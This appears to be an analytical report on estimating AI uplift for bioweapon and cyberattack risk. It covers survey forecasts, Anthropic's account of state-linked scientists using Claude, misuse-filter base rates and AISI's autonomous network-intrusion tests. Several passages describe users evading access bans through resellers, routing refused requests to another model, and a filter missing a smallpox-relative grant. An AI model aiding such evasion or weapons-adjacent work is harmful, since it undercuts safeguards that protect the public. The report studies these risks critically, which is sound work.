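Other researchers have skipped the stages and asked people directly how a test result would change the risk. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Righetti used some of their answers in his model. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

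Most of the experts expected that to happen after 2030. According to a memo by the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implies that the risk had increased fivefold by then.

There are good reasons not to take this estimate literally. The same experts gave a risk of only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, which would be far more dangerous than a high test score. The more dangerous scenario should have received the higher estimate, so the experts probably couldn't distinguish finely between hypothetical scenarios. They also expected safeguards on models and DNA orders to bring the 1.25% back down to 0.4%.

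A later survey found a weaker link between capability and risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one from a laboratory accident, that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, even though o3's virology result was already known. The median fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning that the Active Site trial had found no significant uplift.

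The institute also asked the forecasters to suppose that, in a repeat of the trial, 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose to 0.7%. A gain of 20 percentage points in the laboratory therefore added about 0.4 points to their estimate, whereas a gain of 10 points adds nearly 0.9 points in Righetti's model. The comparison is rough because the two define outbreaks differently, and Righetti's condition requires people to complete the whole process. But even forecasters who accept that laboratory uplift matters can estimate a different effect from the one in Righetti's model.

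### The objection that the evidence is too thin

In 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published research and called it "nascent, often speculative in nature". Because no study connected better information to success at the later stages of an attack, they concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological risk.

In one early study, groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how to cause a pandemic, and the researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. The study had no comparison group that used only the internet. The three later studies in the review that did have one, including the RAND and OpenAI trials, found no clear uplift. The same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three.

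The review's summary of results is now out of date for work done at a computer. Zhang and colleagues have since found large gains for novices on biology questions, and Anthropic has reported significant improvements in specialists' written plans. The objection about later stages has held up better, given the Active Site trial's null result.

Righetti's model partly answers the objection because it considers the whole chain from intention to harm, as Peppin and colleagues recommended. It also lets a sceptic dispute a specific number. For example, the review's figure of about 30,000 people with the necessary skills and materials came partly from Righetti's earlier work. His 2025 model puts the number who could make a known virus at 89,000, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000.

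But dividing a problem into stages doesn't create evidence about them. Righetti acknowledges that the evidence is weakest on people's intentions and on whether known viruses would spread, both of which directly affect the result. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also describes current attempts to quantify AI risk as nascent. The model is therefore more useful for showing the assumptions a given estimate requires than for giving a developer a precise figure such as 1.0%.

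The main sources are also less independent than they appear. Righetti built the model, co-wrote the survey that informed it, and helped lead the trial that tests one of the model's parameters. Gryphon Scientific worked on the early uplift studies and wrote a report that Righetti used to estimate escalation. Its owner was also one of his six expert reviewers. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and isn't a sign of bias, but agreement between these sources should count for less than agreement between independent ones.

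Thin evidence doesn't establish that the risk is low, either. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that when people believe a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, greater uncertainty about that belief should usually make them more worried. This is reasonable when the estimate is close to zero, because the true risk can be far above the estimate but only slightly below it. The argument doesn't justify choosing the highest figure in the range.

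### Novices or experts?

Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to model. Trained people know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model first. By the time a trial detects uplift among novices, trained people may have had it for years. The historical cases also involved people with training. Ivins was a specialist, and according to Tin and colleagues, a man with a master's degree in organic chemistry led Aum Shinrikyo's work on the sarin attack.

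Righetti focuses on people without advanced training because they are the least able to succeed today, so AI could improve their chances the most. In his model, a PhD's chance of laboratory success starts at 20% and can rise at most fivefold. A science graduate's chance starts at 1% and could in principle rise a hundredfold. There are also more than 100 times as many science graduates.

His model does include specialists, and they account for most of its estimate of today's risk. The annual chance of an attempted attack by someone able to carry it out is 0.35% for biology PhDs, 0.1% for science graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. In the AI scenario, science graduates become the largest source of risk, so the two sides could both be right at different times.

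This ranking depends on the assumption that a capable PhD is ten times as likely to attempt an attack as a capable science graduate. Righetti argues that specialists are more aware of the possibility and more likely to try because they expect to succeed. If the rates were equal, science graduates would already account for four to five times as much risk as PhDs, since about 100,000 of them could succeed compared with 22,000 PhDs. The historical record contains too few cases to test the assumption.

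The model may still understate the danger from specialists. It uses the same chance of escalation and the same number of deaths for every group, although the reviewers thought the chance of escalation should vary with training. A specialist might make something more dangerous than a novice could, and AI might help most with that. The model would count this help only as a greater chance of making a known virus.

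Righetti's estimate also leaves out states, which have done the most harm with biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list 18 cases of confirmed or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000. One Japanese attack in China caused an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, far more than all recorded biological attacks by terrorists combined. Most of these cases came before the international ban on biological weapons, so they are a poor guide to how often states would use such weapons now. But a developer that relied only on Righetti's estimate would have no figure for what its model might add to a state programme.

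## Can records of real use separate weapons work from ordinary biology?

Righetti's model leaves out states, but most of the best-documented cases of worrying biological use of AI involve scientists with state links. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes five such cases, four of them with a state or military connection. Anthropic believes no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

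Records of real use seldom show why someone asked for help, and weapons research can produce nearly the same conversations as ordinary biology. The five cases are good evidence that scientists use Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, sometimes for sensitive work, but poor evidence that any of those scientists was working on a weapon.

### Anthropic's five cases

In each case the user had bypassed Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries, and Anthropic closed the accounts it found. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, but it describes the people as working scientists and says, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

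The first case began in May 2026, when an automatic safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research (which gives an organism new or stronger properties) on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. It suggested that civilians would run the project, but the work would take place at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic shut the platform out, but its operator returned within days. The filter blocked every exchange about the application, but Claude later gave editorial help with the project's research outputs. Anthropic infers from these outputs that the work had gone beyond a proposal.

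The same month, Anthropic found a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The project was at a very early stage. Filters on the stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used two of the weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, for planning, data analysis and writing. This is the only case for which Anthropic explicitly estimates uplift. It judged the help limited, mostly clerical, and much less than a more capable model would have provided.

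A third scientist used Claude Opus 5 through a reseller that had more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, Claude drafted the scientist's entire grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The filter didn't block the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus.

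The last two cases concern substances that can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them, as part of a state-supported programme whose stated goal was to find new medicines. Another used it to redesign toxins by computer under a national research programme and to help write quarterly progress reports. This researcher told Claude to keep the reports vague about which toxins and proteins were involved. The filter mostly didn't intervene in either case, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

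Anthropic gives no uplift estimate for the orthopoxvirus, venom or toxin work. It says only that, in the dual-use projects it has seen, Claude's help ranged from organising documents to "true research assistance and acceleration".

| Subject | Innocent explanation | Dangerous explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | The scientists want vaccines or drugs for a disease with no licensed treatment | A military institute wants a more harmful virus |
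| Bird flu | The results would help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early | The results would help someone create such a strain |
| Orthopoxviruses | Knowing how the virus evades immunity helps scientists weaken it | The same knowledge helps someone preserve or strengthen that ability |
| Venoms | The programme is looking for painkillers and antidepressants, as it claims | The programme also wants incapacitating agents |
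| Toxins | The researcher wants new medicines and is guarding unpublished work | The researcher wants new toxic agents and is hiding them |

Anthropic points out that research like the bird flu work also creates opportunities for laboratory accidents, so showing that a project has nothing to do with weapons wouldn't show that it is safe.

### Weapons developers or ordinary scientists?

Experts who read the same five cases reached different conclusions. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story by Volz, quotes two who reviewed the findings before publication. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, saw "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world support for the concern that bad actors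 were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making harmful pathogens.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that it was "not possible to determine" what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme, and that treating the cases as evidence of a secret one would be a leap. Another expert, who asked for anonymity, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help that their American and European colleagues already get.

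Weber's argument rests partly on the prior probability that a scientist is doing weapons work. He told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. If he is right, a virologist in one of those countries is more likely to be doing weapons work than a virologist elsewhere. But any country with a weapons programme also has many biologists who don't work on it, and Anthropic hasn't said which countries the five scientists were in.

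Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. He points out that the pathogens already threaten public health somewhere in the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. This argument is more persuasive for the viruses than for the venoms and toxins. The anonymous expert's claim is easier to support, because the cases are also compatible with weapons research.

Anthropic's position is closer to Koblentz's than to Weber's. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon, but that a military institution doing gain-of-function research is concerning. Both statements can be true, since a 5% chance of weapons work on a virus would worry most people even though the scientists would probably be innocent.

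To judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and any other evidence that the country has such a programme. Chatbot conversations contain little of this information. Anthropic presumably knows enough about some of the scientists to look up the rest. Withholding their names protects people who may have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents outsiders from checking Weber's or Koblentz's interpretation.

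### Biopreparat

Even a full record of what a scientist believed might not show what the work was for. Anthropic's historical example is Biopreparat, a Soviet programme whose ultimate aim was to create and produce biological weapons. By Anthropic's account, it employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's purpose. The source is Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director before he defected to the United States in 1992. He described scientists who learned the purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

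If those scientists had used a chatbot, many would have sincerely described their work as vaccine research. Suppose 80% of the scientists in a secret weapons programme believe their work is peaceful, compared with 100% of those in a real vaccine programme. A sincere statement of peaceful purpose is good evidence of the scientist's own intentions, but its likelihood ratio of 0.8 would only lower the probability that the programme is for weapons from 10% to about 8%.

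An innocent-looking conversation should raise suspicion of weapons work only if weapons researchers look innocent more often than innocent people do. Otherwise, it should leave the suspicion almost unchanged or lower it slightly. Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated people, while sophisticated people make their requests look beneficial. That is plausible, but ordinary scientists' requests look beneficial too, and there are far more ordinary scientists.

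Biopreparat also can't show how common such programmes are. Anthropic chose it because it turned out to be a weapons programme. Estimating the chance that a state-funded virology project is a front would also require counting the projects that were what they seemed.

### How common the warning signs are

Because the scientists' own descriptions are so inconclusive, much of the suspicion comes from military affiliations, hidden locations and vague descriptions. Each of these signs is weaker evidence if it is also common among ordinary researchers in the same countries.

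**Military affiliation.** Koblentz notes that the US military conducts and pays for research on infectious diseases that could endanger its troops. Gounder adds that a new agreement on biodefence and pandemic preparedness could shift as much as $2 billion from the National Institutes of Health to the Pentagon. Scientists funded by that money would gain a military affiliation even if they kept studying the same things. Weapons research is still probably more likely at a military institute than at a civilian university, so a military affiliation should count as some evidence of weapons work. Nobody can say how much without knowing how many ordinary virologists in blocked countries have such an affiliation, and there seem to be no published figures on this.

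**Hiding one's location** is a nearly worthless sign for comparing researchers within a blocked country, because none of them can use Claude without doing it. It also has an everyday explanation. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained software to recognise wording typical of early ChatGPT, such as frequent use of "delve", and ran it on the abstracts of scientific preprints. By August 2023, an estimated 22% of preprints from China showed signs of ChatGPT, which wasn't legally available there, compared with 11% from countries that had access. The software wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints written before ChatGPT existed, but errors of that size can't explain the gap. The figures are three years old and concern a different company's model, but they suggest that getting round such restrictions was common among Chinese scientists long before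 Anthropic published its cases.

The resellers' customers seem equally ordinary. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among them. A reseller's behaviour can also be mistaken for a customer's. In the orthopoxvirus case, the randomly generated email address and the shared connections to banned accounts belonged to a reselling service with more than a dozen customers, so they are not evidence about the customer who wanted a grant application.

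Passing refused requests to another model looks more deliberate because it avoids a safety filter, not just a geographic restriction. But honest researchers also have a reason to do it. Wintermute and colleagues found that some models refuse many legitimate research tasks, and the chikungunya platform's developer described the feature as a remedy for excessive refusals.

**Vague descriptions.** Scientists may leave out details to protect unpublished results from rivals, to follow a funder's confidentiality rules or to avoid setting off a filter. In the toxin case, the progress reports were vague, so the researcher was apparently keeping details from the reports' readers more than from Claude. That might reflect secrecy within a weapons programme or caution about a document that many people would see. Materials from the chikungunya project emphasised that the changes to the virus removed functions,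 though the grant application had proposed enhancing the virus. The materials might disguise the proposed work or accurately describe different experiments. Nobody appears to have measured how often ordinary scientists write this way.

The next table uses invented rates to show what the three signs could add up to.

| Sign | Weapons researchers who show it | Ordinary researchers using Claude in blocked countries who show it | Likelihood ratio |
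|---|---|---|---|
| Military affiliation | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Hidden location | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Vague descriptions | 60% | 20% | 3 |

Suppose one in 1,000 biologists using Claude in blocked countries is doing weapons research. If the three signs were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 12, so seeing all three in one user would raise the probability of weapons research from 0.1% to about 1.2%. The true probability is probably lower, because military institutes tend to require secrecy about ordinary work too, which makes the third sign more likely when the first is present.

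Choosing the wrong comparison group would greatly change the answer. Suppose 1% of all Claude users hide their location. Someone who compared the scientist with all users would give the hidden location a ratio of 100 instead of 1. Starting from the same probability of one in 1,000, they would conclude that the scientist had about a 55% chance of being a weapons researcher. This would count the same fact twice, because the starting probability already refers to people in blocked countries.

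### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic's account gives only one sentence to anything like a comparison group. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

This is the most useful number Anthropic published for interpreting the five cases. The cases look suspicious partly because of a link to such an institution, yet most of the projects with that link were ordinary. Even if every project with dual-use potential were aimed at a weapon, fewer than half of the 35 would be weapons work. That assumption is extreme, since vaccine research also has dual-use potential.

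Anthropic also doesn't give the number of projects with dual-use potential, which could be three or fifteen. It doesn't explain how it linked activity to an institution or say how many accounts it searched, and readers can't tell whether any of the five cases were among the 35. Without knowing how many biologists in those countries used Claude that month, readers can't judge whether 35 is a large or tiny share.

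The five cases have no denominator. Anthropic describes all the cases in its publication, which also covers cyberattacks and other misuse, as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical ones. The most worrying handful from a very large number of conversations will look worrying even if none of the users is building a weapon.

News coverage can omit even the denominators that are available. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN story by McPhillips, describes about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity" but leaves out that most were ordinary. Anthropic uses a similar phrase in the sentence just before its account of the sweep, but there it refers to the wider range of cases on its platform. A reader of the CNN story would think Anthropic had found about 35 suspicious projects in a month, when the true number could be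 far smaller.

### One dangerous user in 10,000

Screening conversations for weapons work runs into the base-rate problem even with a good filter. In an invented example, one user in 10,000 has weapons intent. A filter catches 90% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users:

- 100 have weapons intent, and the filter flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 do not, and the filter flags 9,999 of them.

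Of the 10,089 people flagged, only 90, or 0.9%, are dangerous. The filter is still useful, because a flagged user is about 90 times as likely to be dangerous as a randomly chosen one. But treating a flag as proof would be wrong more than 99% of the time, and the filter misses ten dangerous users.

The result depends heavily on two numbers that Anthropic hasn't published for its own users. The filter catches 90% of the dangerous ones in every row of the table.

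| Users with weapons intent | Other users wrongly flagged | Flagged users who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 48% |

The first row may be the most realistic for virologists, whose everyday questions look much more like weapons research than other people's do. Heavy use also raises the chance of a false flag, and the bird flu researcher sent and received thousands of messages. If a filter wrongly flags one message in 1,000 and its errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one flag.

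Investigators can improve on the filter by studying the flagged accounts, as Anthropic did. Suppose they identify 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly suspect 5% of the others. Their suspects would include 81 dangerous users and about 500 innocent ones, so 14% would be dangerous, up from 0.9% of the flagged accounts. This estimate assumes that they use information the filter didn't have. If they rely on the same features of the same conversations, they will repeat many of its mistakes.

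The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic, after a gap in its protections for contractors, had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about nine in every million chats. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from tests in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful output. Staff read those 62 transcripts and 30 from the tests, and found a handful of conversations with dual-use potential but no clearly concerning misuse.

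About 95% of the alarms came from Anthropic staff or people hired to test the system, and reading the rest produced no clear case of misuse. Contractors aren't representative of the public, and the count leaves out anything the checking model missed. But someone told only that Anthropic had found 1,197 high-risk biology transcripts would have formed a very different impression.

### Intent, capability and uplift

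A claim that someone used AI to develop a biological weapon combines three claims: that the person or programme wanted a weapon (intent), that they could do the work (capability), and that the model made them better at it (uplift). Evidence for one can be strong while evidence for the others is weak.

| Question | What Anthropic's cases show | What would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did they want a weapon? | Unknown in all five cases | Funding, publications, and who receives the results |
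| Could they do the work? | Probably yes for much of the virus research, since the groups seem to have had suitable laboratories or materials | Inspections, or published experiments |
| Did Claude make them better at it? | A little in the bird flu case, by Anthropic's estimate, and no estimate for the others | A comparison with similar scientists working without Claude |

The evidence is strongest on capability, but that capability is mostly the scientists' own. The orthopoxvirus application described access to high-containment facilities, and Anthropic thinks the bird flu group probably had the virus itself. The scientists would have had the facilities and the virus without Claude.

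Some coverage merged the three claims. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the company's models "to develop biological weapons", but Anthropic expressly declined to say that the researchers intended to do so. McPhillips quoted Anthropic's line that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which comes from the part on cyberattacks. The biological cases don't support that claim because they involved trained scientists. In Gounder's summary, the bird flu researcher spent weeks trying to make a strain that spreads better between people, whereas Anthropic described early plans for experiments in animals.

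*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) does quote Anthropic's own conclusion, which is narrower. The company takes the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are associated with significant dual-use research and routinely evade Anthropic's controls, not as evidence of imminent biological threats uplifted by Claude. The claim about state actors has much better support than any claim about weapons, though "state actors of concern" may suggest more about the individual scientists than Anthropic knows. Anthropic also uses the cases to argue for limiting the most advanced biological help to vetted users, and that argument doesn't depend on whether anyone was building a weapon.

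Anthropic's one uplift estimate is also less reliable than it looks. Anthropic describes the help in the bird flu case as clerical, but its description includes coming up with and designing studies, which many scientists would consider the least clerical part of their work. Anthropic is confident that the help was limited partly because it believes Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 can't do expert-level biology. The estimate therefore relies on some of the evidence from model tests and isn't an independent check on it.

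Claude's contribution looks largest in the orthopoxvirus case, where it took an hour to write a grant application that might take a scientist weeks. A better application might win a grant that the laboratory would otherwise have lost, or the scientist might have written one just as good more slowly. Either way, the case doesn't show how much Claude would help with the experiments.

Users of the chikungunya platform could get answers from another company's model when Claude refused, so the baseline for measuring Claude's uplift is that model, and Claude may add little to it. But the operator restored access to Claude within days of losing it, so customers presumably thought it was better for at least some of their work. This is evidence that Claude is useful to biologists in general, but not that it is useful for the dangerous parts of the work, where its filters were most likely to block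 requests.

Anthropic could learn more from its records by mixing the conversations from these cases with those from the ordinary projects in its sweep, removing all account details, and giving them to outside biologists. If the biologists couldn't pick out the suspicious projects, the suspicion would have to come from the affiliations and the concealment, not the science. They could also estimate, for each conversation, what the scientist would probably have done without Claude's answer. These estimates would still be expert opinion, but they would cover all five cases and allow comparison with ordinary research.

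## Why are cyber findings read too high or too low?

Unlike biologists, cyber evaluators can run the attack itself, and they have enough real attacks to count. But a test network differs from a real company's in ways that can raise or lower a result, and counts of attacks rarely show what the attackers would have done without AI.

The skills that make a model useful to attackers also help defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used such models for two weeks to search its own cloud systems for mistakes. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. *90 Days Later* (Typanski, 2026) describes similar searches by the developers of Zeek, a network security program, mostly using OpenAI's models. The developers published 74 security advisories within a few months, although several initiatives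 contributed to that total.

An attacker who searched first could have found the same flaws. The harm therefore depends partly on who searches first and how quickly defenders fix them, and a test of the model alone can't measure either.

### AISI's hardest test network

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest simulated network the institute has built. Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier tests, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. This time it planted none and followed many standard defensive practices. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of one part of the network and gave them no human help.

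| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success | No success |

Luck is unlikely to explain this result. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate. But every attempt used the same network with the same misconfigurations, so more attempts would narrow the interval without showing how the model would do on other networks.

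The headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. To measure how much faster the model is than a person, AISI would have to time skilled people on the same network.

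The cost is harder to dismiss. Suppose a defended network cut the success rate to one in 20, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones. Each success would then cost about $3,400, which is still cheap for a criminal group that expects a large ransom. A defender might notice the first failed attempt and block further ones, but the attacker could try 20 different organisations instead.

### Errors in both directions

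AISI listed many differences between its test and a real attack, and Zorz (2026) summarises most of them in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The table sorts the main ones by whether they probably make the result too high or too low as an estimate of how well the models would do against a real organisation.

| Test condition | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No security team watched or responded | Too high | Nobody could notice the attack and stop it |
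| A set-up error gave the models extra access at the start | Too high | They could skip part of the work of breaking in |
| AISI had turned off one standard protection, and the software lacked recent updates | Too high | A well-run company might have had both |
| AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Too high for the public product | Ordinary users would meet refusals and filters |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear | The models had less to search but fewer ways in |
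| The models had no internet access | Too low | They could not look anything up |
| No person guided the models, and their budget was limited | Too low | A determined attacker could provide more of both |

The conditions that make the result too low can't have lowered the two Astra models' success rate, which was 100%. They could only have made the attacks slower or more expensive. They matter more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed but which AISI thinks might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence that it is safe than the Astra models' success is that they are capable.

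The set-up error is probably less serious than it sounds. The models had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The result is therefore strong evidence about what they can do from a foothold, but much weaker evidence about whether they can get one. Some attackers don't need to break in themselves, because criminals already sell access to networks they have broken into. AISI's next version of the network will test the two starting points separately.

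The missing security team is more important. AISI's test in April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier network, also lacked one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI said it could not be sure how the model would do against well-defended systems, partly because the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has automated protection, but it still has nobody to respond to alerts.

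With defenders present, speed would matter much more. Suppose they had a 10% chance each hour of noticing an attack and stopping it. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would escape them about 20% of the time, and one as long as GPT-6 Astra's only about 1% of the time. Both models score 100% on Zero Energy, so their scores don't show this difference in speed, which could determine whether a real attack succeeds. The true hourly chance could be much higher or lower, depending on how much noise the model makes.

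Tests with small budgets can understate what a model can do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI study, tested seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Judging by its price, even the cheapest run used about 20 million, so a test capped at 10 million would probably have recorded no successes.

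Supporting software can matter as much as the budget. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far each could get through a network intrusion without help, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the model ranked 15th matched the leader once the firm gave it software designed for attacks. That result comes from only one model in the firm's own test.

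### What AISI concluded

AISI concluded that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, using routes nobody had planted. It also saw them carry out original security research, which no model had done on its earlier networks. It considers this a rapid advance since April but can't measure how much harder Zero Energy is than the network Mythos Preview completed.

A test that records only complete success can make progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model's chance of completing each one rises from 75% to 97%. Its chance of completing all ten rises from 6% to 74%. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 separate challenges using real systems. It solved 86 (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it looks much less like a sudden jump from inability to mastery. Complete success still matters,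 because victims care mainly about whether the whole attack succeeds.

The institute says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's Critical cyber threshold. A model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Whether the results show this depends on what counts as hardened. Zero Energy had many of the protections of a well-run network but not the people who would normally monitor it.

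AISI also calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for what the models can do on a network like this one, since better software or human guidance could only improve the result. But the result is not a minimum for real attacks, because active defenders could push the success rate well below 100%.

AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. For a skilled team that could have taken over the same network in a week, the uplift is mainly in time and cost. For a novice who could never have done it, the uplift could be almost the entire attack. Without waiting for that measurement, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

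### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

An attacker has to find a flaw and then turn it into a working attack, and a model may be much better at one than the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two abilities separately in June, using the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It found a clear jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

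For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found two understandable reasons why some sceptics had argued that the models were about equal. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one released to Anthropic's partners in April. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't show how far ahead the April version was.

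Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this rise may be due to more searching rather than to the model's ability, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its partners to search their software with it. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

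An increase of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. If the organisations had tripled their searching and the number of finds had risen in proportion, the better model would account for a factor of only 1.2. But searchers usually find the easy flaws first, so tripling the searching should less than triple the finds, and the model's share would be larger. Calculating how much larger would require figures for spending before and after April.

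Epoch AI also cites curl, an open-source project whose code is among the most heavily audited in the world. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project had already used. Epoch AI infers that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but the result would look much the same if decades of checking had left few flaws for any tool to find. Like the Los Alamos laboratory task that nearly everyone passed, curl gave a better model little chance to stand out.

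The startup AISLE has claimed that even small open models can recognise several of the software flaws that Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence than it sounds if the testers first pointed the models to the right piece of code, since knowing where to look is most of the difficulty.

Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws probably comes from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both save human time, which could matter a great deal to a small team of defenders or attackers. Epoch AI rejects the view that the model's abilities were just hype.

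### Human studies of cyber uplift

Controlled studies of whether models help people carry out cyberattacks have mostly found no significant uplift. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an early one, in which 62 Meta employees attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), half were offensive security experts and half were technical staff without that background. Neither half did significantly better with the model.

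Everyone used the model second, after some practice, which should have made the model look more helpful than it was. This makes the lack of a clear gain slightly more convincing, unless people were tired or the second challenge was harder. But each half had only 31 people, too few to exclude a moderate effect.

AISI commissioned the largest trial from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three simulated attacks, each with several stages. Completion rates generally did not differ significantly between the two groups.

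On the easiest attack, novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to finish than novices without it. For people with technical backgrounds, the gain was five points. If there were 40 novices in each group and 20% of those without AI finished, the study would detect a true gain of 18 points only a little over 40% of the time, so the lack of statistical significance is weak evidence against a gain that large. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks could reveal only a very large effect.

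The models helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave people basic skills or the motivation to continue, more than a general boost at every stage. Novices with AI also finished challenges 2.2 times as fast, though this difference counts only the people who finished and wasn't statistically significant. Half of the novices with AI met refusals, so models without safeguards might have helped more.

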